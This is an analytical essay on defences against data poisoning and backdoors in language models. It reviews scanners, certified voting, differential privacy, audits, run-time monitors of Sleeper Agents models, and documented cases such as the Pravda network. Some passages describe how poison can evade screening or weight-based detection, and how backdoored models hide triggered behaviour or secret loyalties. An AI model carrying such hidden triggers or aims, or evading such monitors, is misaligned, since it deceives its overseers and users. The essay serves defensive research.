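Several researchers have come close to saying that no practical defence exists against poisoned pretraining data, but their claims are narrower. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) wrote that the security community had "yet to reach consensus on a practical and scalable defense" against backdoors in language models. Graf and colleagues call the behaviours that poison introduces "difficult to detect and mitigate", and NIST is similarly cautious in its taxonomy about finding poison in large datasets. Hughes, Xing and colleagues are the bluntest. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about a collection of backdoored test models, they argue that defending against a well-made backdoor "is not possible unless the defender knows the attack objective".

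These statements concern different things, and the general claim could mean any of the following:

- No defence guarantees that a model is free of the effects of poison.
- No defence reliably detects poison when the defender does not know what to look for.
- No defence lowers the risk.

Evidence for one of these may not support the others. For example, a scanner that misses one backdoor in ten guarantees nothing, but it still lowers the risk for anyone who uses it.

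Some defences, unlike filters and blocklists, do not depend on recognising a bad web page. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups poisoning defences into methods that remove suspicious examples before training, limit the effect of poison during training, or examine the model afterwards.

### Searching the data for unusual examples

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two methods from 2018, look for poisoned training data by examining the activity it causes inside a model. Researchers developed both for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels.

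In activation clustering, the developer trains a model on the suspect data, runs every example through it and records the activity in one of its last layers. Suppose an attacker has put a small sticker on pictures of speed-limit signs and labelled them as stop signs. The model recognises real stop signs by their shape and colour but the poisoned ones by the sticker, so the recorded activity differs. An algorithm splits the examples labelled "stop sign" into two groups. If one group is small and compact, the developer inspects it, removes any poison and trains again.

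The spectral-signature method uses the same recordings. The developer finds the direction in which the examples vary most and discards those that lie furthest from the average along it. This works if poison causes much of the variation. Suppose that poisoned examples make up a share *p* of the data and that their average lies a distance *d* from the clean average. The variance in that direction is then

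σ² + *p*(1 − *p*)*d*²

where σ² is the ordinary variance within each group. The poison adds as much variance as the ordinary differences between examples only when *d* reaches σ/√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

| Share of poison | Distance needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 32 |
| 250 of the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mix | About 3,500 |

Rarer poison has to be more extreme to be detected, and a distance of 3,500 standard deviations is unrealistic. Activation clustering also struggles with rare poison, because an algorithm that splits billions of documents into two groups is much more likely to separate code from prose than to pick out 250 poisoned documents.

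Web text also has no labels to divide it into smaller groups, but a developer could sort documents by topic or website. If the developer sorted Olmo 3's web documents into a million equal groups and all 250 poisoned documents landed in one, they would make up about 8% of that group, and either method might find them. But an attacker could spread the poisoned documents across many topics, and the developer would have to check a million groups, each of which could raise a false alarm.

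Small datasets are not safe either. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that some poisoned fine-tuning data still works after screening, including screening with both of these methods. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can strengthen poison that looked weak on its own.

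### Training many models and taking a vote

A certified defence is a training method with a mathematical proof that a stated amount of poison cannot change a given output. The developer does not have to find the poison. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published a clear example in 2021, called deep partition aggregation:

1. The developer divides the training data into separate parts by a fixed rule, so that each document goes into exactly one part.
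2. The developer trains one model on each part.
3. The models vote on each output, and the most common answer wins.

A poisoned document can affect only the model that trained on it. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which closes the lead by two. With *k* poisoned documents, the winning answer therefore cannot change if

votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up > 2*k*

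To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the leading answer must be more than 500 votes ahead. That takes at least 501 models that all vote the same way, each trained on only about 0.2% of the data.

The largest dataset that Souly and colleagues used had 260 billion tokens. Dividing it among 501 models would give each about 519 million. At their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of about 26 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of the smallest model they tested. The developer would have to run all 501 of these very weak models for every answer.

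Unanimous votes are also unusual. If 80% of the models chose one answer and the rest chose another, a lead of more than 500 votes would require 834 models. If only 60% agreed, it would require 2,501. A large lead is even harder to get with language models, because they choose each token from tens of thousands of possibilities. A guarantee for a whole paragraph would require a large enough lead at every token.

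In Levine and Feizi's results, the protection shrank quickly on harder tasks. They could guarantee at least half of the test answers against more than 500 added images when classifying handwritten digits, but against only nine when classifying small colour photographs.

The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single document is enough to take over a model. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 poisoned documents were not enough. A developer could therefore get some protection with far fewer models than the proof requires. If five models each trained on a fifth of the data, 250 poisoned documents would put about 50 in each part. An attacker who needed 250 in each of three parts to win the vote would have to get about 1,250 into the dataset. This arrangement has no certified guarantee, and the developer would lose a lot of model quality to force an attacker to plant five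 times as many documents.

Voting is more realistic for fine-tuning, where every model can start from the same pretrained model and needs little extra training. The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, because any backdoor in the shared starting model would affect every vote.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Developers normally use it to stop a model from revealing its training data, but the same limit applies to poison. A training method *M* has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible models,

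*P*(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × *P*(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*) + δ

Let *S* be the set of all models with a particular backdoor. If ε is small, adding one poisoned record can hardly change the probability that training produces a model in *S*. The developer achieves this by limiting how far each record can move the model's parameters and adding random noise at every training step.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it had pretrained with differential privacy from the start. Google reported an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is shorter than many documents.

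The guarantee weakens quickly when an attacker controls several records. For *k* records, ε becomes *k*ε, and δ grows too. Suppose that training on clean data had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain behaviour:

| Poisoned sequences | Total ε | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.04% |
| 6 | 12 | 16% |
| 7 | 14 | 100% |
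| 250 | 500 | 100% |

With 250 records, the bound multiplies the original chance by e^500, or about 10^217. No probability can exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. The guarantee is even weaker for the poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues, which averaged 1,680 tokens and would each cover at least two sequences. For 250 such documents, ε would be at least 1,000.

Google could restore the guarantee by adding more noise. To keep the total ε at 2 for 500 sequences, it would need an ε of 0.004 per sequence. But noise makes a model less capable, and Google already described VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

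An attack might fail even where the guarantee doesn't rule it out, because limiting the influence of each sequence may weaken a backdoor much more than the mathematics can prove. Someone would have to plant harmless poison in a training run like VaultGemma's to find out. Google built that model to protect privacy, not to resist poisoning.

Voting and differential privacy both have mathematical proofs behind them, but neither gives a useful guarantee against a few hundred poisoned documents without trade-offs that a developer of a leading model would reject. Current pretraining therefore has no guarantee of safety.

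### Scanning a model for a hidden trigger

A developer can also leave the data alone and examine the finished model. The best-documented scanner comes from Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger, and it works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and records what it writes under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples from their training, trigger included.
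2. It looks for strings that recur in this output.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and measures the model's reaction. With a real trigger, the model tends to process the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, and its answers become less varied.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without the ten best candidates. If one of them changes the answers enough, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

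The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence after a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. On poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, it detected 83% of the fixed-sentence backdoors, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two other scanners from 2025.

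Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would matter for anyone checking a public repository. If 10 of 10,000 models had backdoors, a scanner with this detection rate would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about 100 clean models.

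The scanner also depends more on knowing the backdoor's behaviour in advance than Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest. They used a program that counts security flaws in code to decide whether a model had the insecure-code backdoor. That program would not detect biased product recommendations, for example, and they acknowledge that other behaviours would need other scoring functions.

The scanner was tested only on backdoors introduced through fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on a small poisoned dataset may memorise it well enough to repeat it, but a model pretrained on 250 poisoned documents among billions could memorise them much less well. It also helps the scanner that triggers are "fuzzy", meaning that part of a trigger or a similar phrase often works too. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training soon stopped their models from responding to similar phrases, so the scanner might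 have more difficulty finding a backdoor from early in pretraining.

Microsoft's announcement of its backdoor scanner, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), recommends the tool as one part of a larger defence "rather than a silver bullet". The scanner cannot check a model that outsiders can reach only through an online service. Microsoft already scans prominent models in its catalogue for ordinary malware, but it presented the backdoor scanner as research and did not announce plans to use it on the catalogue.

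### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Other scanners compare the suspect model with one the defender trusts. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because none of the prompts triggers it. The defender then gives both models many new prompts and looks for those on which the models differ most.

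The method does not need the exact trigger. In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, and milder prompts about the books also produced large differences. A person reading the top-ranked prompts could work out where to look. But the method only ranks prompts and does not classify models as backdoored or clean, so it has no detection rate to compare with Microsoft's.

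Haselhorst and colleagues measured how well the ranking put relevant prompts near the top, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. A backdoor with an artificial string as its trigger scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. Microsoft's scanner relies on backdoored models memorising their poisoned data, but Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of this in a backdoored model of their own.

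Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one could work for pretrained models, since the trusted model can come from a different family. However, two developers who both use Common Crawl may have trained on the same poisoned pages. If both models had the same backdoor, they might respond to the trigger in similar ways, and the comparison would show a smaller difference.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's parameters from the fine-tuned model's and calculates how strongly the change affects each token in the vocabulary. It then compares these scores with those of a few clean fine-tuned models, since all fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the highest-scoring token was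 part of the trigger. In a separate test of false alarms, an early version of the method flagged two of six clean models, and an adjusted version flagged none.

Khilar also tried to defeat the method and found that an attacker who knew how it worked could train a model to evade it without weakening the backdoor. The method has a more basic limit for pretraining, because it needs a clean copy of the original model. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the original model has the backdoor too, and subtracting one from the other removes the evidence of it.

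Methods that examine a model's parameters have also worked less well on larger models. Khilar cites a detector for poisoned add-ons to language models. Its score fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on backdoors, reached a similar conclusion about large, complex models.

| Scanner | What the defender needs | Result on backdoored models | False alarms |
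|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | 36 of 41 fixed-sentence backdoors and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | The files, a clean model and a wide range of prompts | A ranked list of suspicious prompts | No yes-or-no verdict |
| Khilar | The files, the clean original and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Part of the trigger in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models after adjustment |

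### When the defender knows what to look for

A backdoor's trigger is hard to find even when the defender knows the hidden behaviour. Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and assumed a defender who knew the behaviour and had the model's files, but not the training data. A standard method that searches for prompts producing the behaviour never recovered the planted trigger, and instead found ordinary jailbreaks, which are phrases that get around a model's safety training. The best method, which examined how sharply each token disturbed the parameters responsible for refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

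Qin, Hua and colleagues knew what the backdoored model would do and looked for triggers based on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

Hughes and colleagues argue that an unknown backdoor is impossible to find, partly because models naturally learn harmless links between phrases and behaviours, a point also made in NIST's taxonomy. A scanner that flagged every such link would raise many false alarms. A link alone is therefore not enough to identify an attack, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that planted links can leave other traces, including poisoned training data that the model had memorised.

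Tests on laboratory backdoors may overstate how well both attacks and defences work. Most researchers add the backdoors with a short, cheap round of fine-tuning, and Hughes and colleagues found that this often damages a model in other ways. Their models became easier to jailbreak, and scores on a test of truthfulness changed by up to 10 percentage points. A developer might notice this damage before release. A more careful attacker would cause less damage and leave fewer clues, so scanners could do worse against a real attack than in these tests.

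### Audits that question the model

An audit can find a bias that needs no trigger, because the auditor only has to ask about the right subject. Draganov and colleagues tested audits on models whose poisoned fine-tuning data made them favour Ronald Reagan. Petri, a 2025 tool in which one language model questions the model being tested and another scores the conversation, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores. Direct questions about the model's favourite things worked better. A judge model flagged a problem in 100% of evaluations of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean one. The audits did much worse when the bias appeared only after a trigger.

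Detectors can also monitor a model while people use it. Researchers have tested this on the *Sleeper Agents* models, which Anthropic built to misbehave after a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity could predict when such models were about to misbehave, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The researchers did not need examples containing the trigger. This method might stop a backdoor from doing damage, though it would not find one before release. The tests used models built for the purpose, so real backdoors might be harder to catch.

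In Forethought's rough research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), the author thinks current audits could probably reveal a "secret loyalty", a hidden aim of advancing a particular person's interests, by questioning the model, but expects such loyalties to become harder to detect as models get better at keeping secrets. The author also suspects that leading AI companies now rely on audits alone, without a tamper-proof record of everything in the training data.

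The Forethought note suggests that a company record all its training data, keep details of its audits secret, and let its auditors act after the attacker can no longer change anything. It also proposes an experiment in which the company plants ten known passwords in a model, trains the model to ignore them, and checks whether this also removes an eleventh that the auditors do not know. Forethought has no results for this experiment.

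### What the impossibility proofs cover

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who can read every parameter. Khilar reviews several of these results, some of which rely on mathematical problems that researchers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. One result holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power.

These proofs leave the question open because they assume an attacker who chooses the model's parameters directly. A dishonest supplier could do that, but someone who posts text on the web can't, because the developer's training process determines the parameters.

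Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that this difference matters. Poisoned data can install a backdoor only if the training process learns to recognise the trigger from examples, so the trigger check can't be too complicated to learn. Any check that simple should also be simple enough for a defender with the model's parameters to reconstruct. If the argument holds, poisoned web data cannot produce the undetectable backdoors in the proofs. Finding the backdoors it can produce may still be impractical in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

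The claim that nothing reliably detects unknown poison is therefore mostly right in practice, though nobody has proved that reliable detection is impossible. Scanners can find simple backdoors in small and medium-sized models without knowing the trigger. None of the scanners described here has been shown to do this for a backdoor planted by a few hundred poisoned documents in the pretraining data of a leading commercial model.

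### How much partial defences raise the cost

Some measures lower the risk. Hash checks stop attackers from replacing files, provided that users run the checks, and even a filter designed for another purpose forces an attacker to publish more text. Combining several measures lowers the risk further.

Suppose an attacker wants 250 poisoned comments to reach the final training data with their trigger phrases intact. The rates below come from the experiments by Graf and colleagues, except for the second defence, which is hypothetical. The calculation assumes that each step works independently.

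| Defences in place | Comments the attacker has to post |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| Dolma 3's extraction and filters, which about 4% of comments survive | About 6,300 |
| The same, with an extractor that also removes nine in ten of the comments it now keeps | About 63,000 |
| The same, with every page rewritten before training, which 6.7% of triggers survive | About 940,000 |

The attacker would now need 940,000 comments, more than 3,700 times the earlier figure of 250. Someone with automated tools could post that many, but moderators, spam filters and deduplication would have many more chances to detect the pattern. Comments are also usually much shorter than the documents that Souly and colleagues used, so 250 might not be enough.

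These figures apply only to comments that carry a trigger. An attacker who controls a website does not need comment sections, and rewriting does little against false claims.

Defenders can also add measures after training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a specialised form of training that removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training, without knowledge of the trigger. The paper correctly notes that neither this training nor the classifiers that monitor for misbehaviour "establishes a general certificate", but companies routinely use security measures without one. Spam filters and virus scanners also miss some attacks, and few people consider them useless.

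Developers have good reason to use several imperfect defences, but little basis for telling customers that these rule out poisoning. Souly and colleagues call for defences that "work at scale even for constant-number poisoned samples". To test whether its defences meet that standard, a developer could plant the harmless test backdoors that Zhang, Rando and colleagues proposed, but it would have to do so before filtering the data.

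### Documented cases outside the laboratory

A successful laboratory attack shows what is possible if poisoned data reaches the model. Confirming a real incident would require evidence that someone deliberately placed the data, that a developer trained on it, and that this changed the model. The public cases all lack some of this evidence, some more than others.

| Case | Deliberately placed online | Reached training data | Changed a released model |
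|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain and other anti-AI tools | Yes | Found in Common Crawl, with one page in FineWeb | Not shown |
| The Pravda network | Yes | Possible, but not shown | Not shown |
| Text in GitHub repositories and DeepSeek's R1 | Yes | Inferred from the model's behaviour | Reported, but without access to the data |

The DeepSeek case, which Banerjee and Aarne describe, comes closest to a complete example, but only DeepSeek could confirm the link.

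The Pravda network is more worrying because of who is behind it. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, describes it as a Russian-linked influence operation that puts manipulated content where AI developers may collect it, including in several language editions of Wikipedia. A chatbot that repeats a claim from this content may have learned it in training or found it through a web search while answering. To tell which, a tester can turn off web search and ask again, though a model that still repeats the claim could have learned it from another source.

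INSS also mentions manipulations of Wikipedia and LAION as examples of poisoning. Carlini and colleagues, who did the best-known research on both, altered neither Wikipedia nor the published LAION datasets.

No attack on pretraining data has been fully confirmed. This is some evidence that large, successful attacks are rare, since a model with a strong and obvious bias would attract attention. It is much weaker evidence that backdoors are rare, because a victim may never type the trigger. Developers also have little incentive to disclose poison they find in their own data.

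Developers can block the Pravda network's known websites and search the data they have already collected for pages from them. Text copied from those sites into Wikipedia is harder to catch, because the dataset records Wikipedia as the source.
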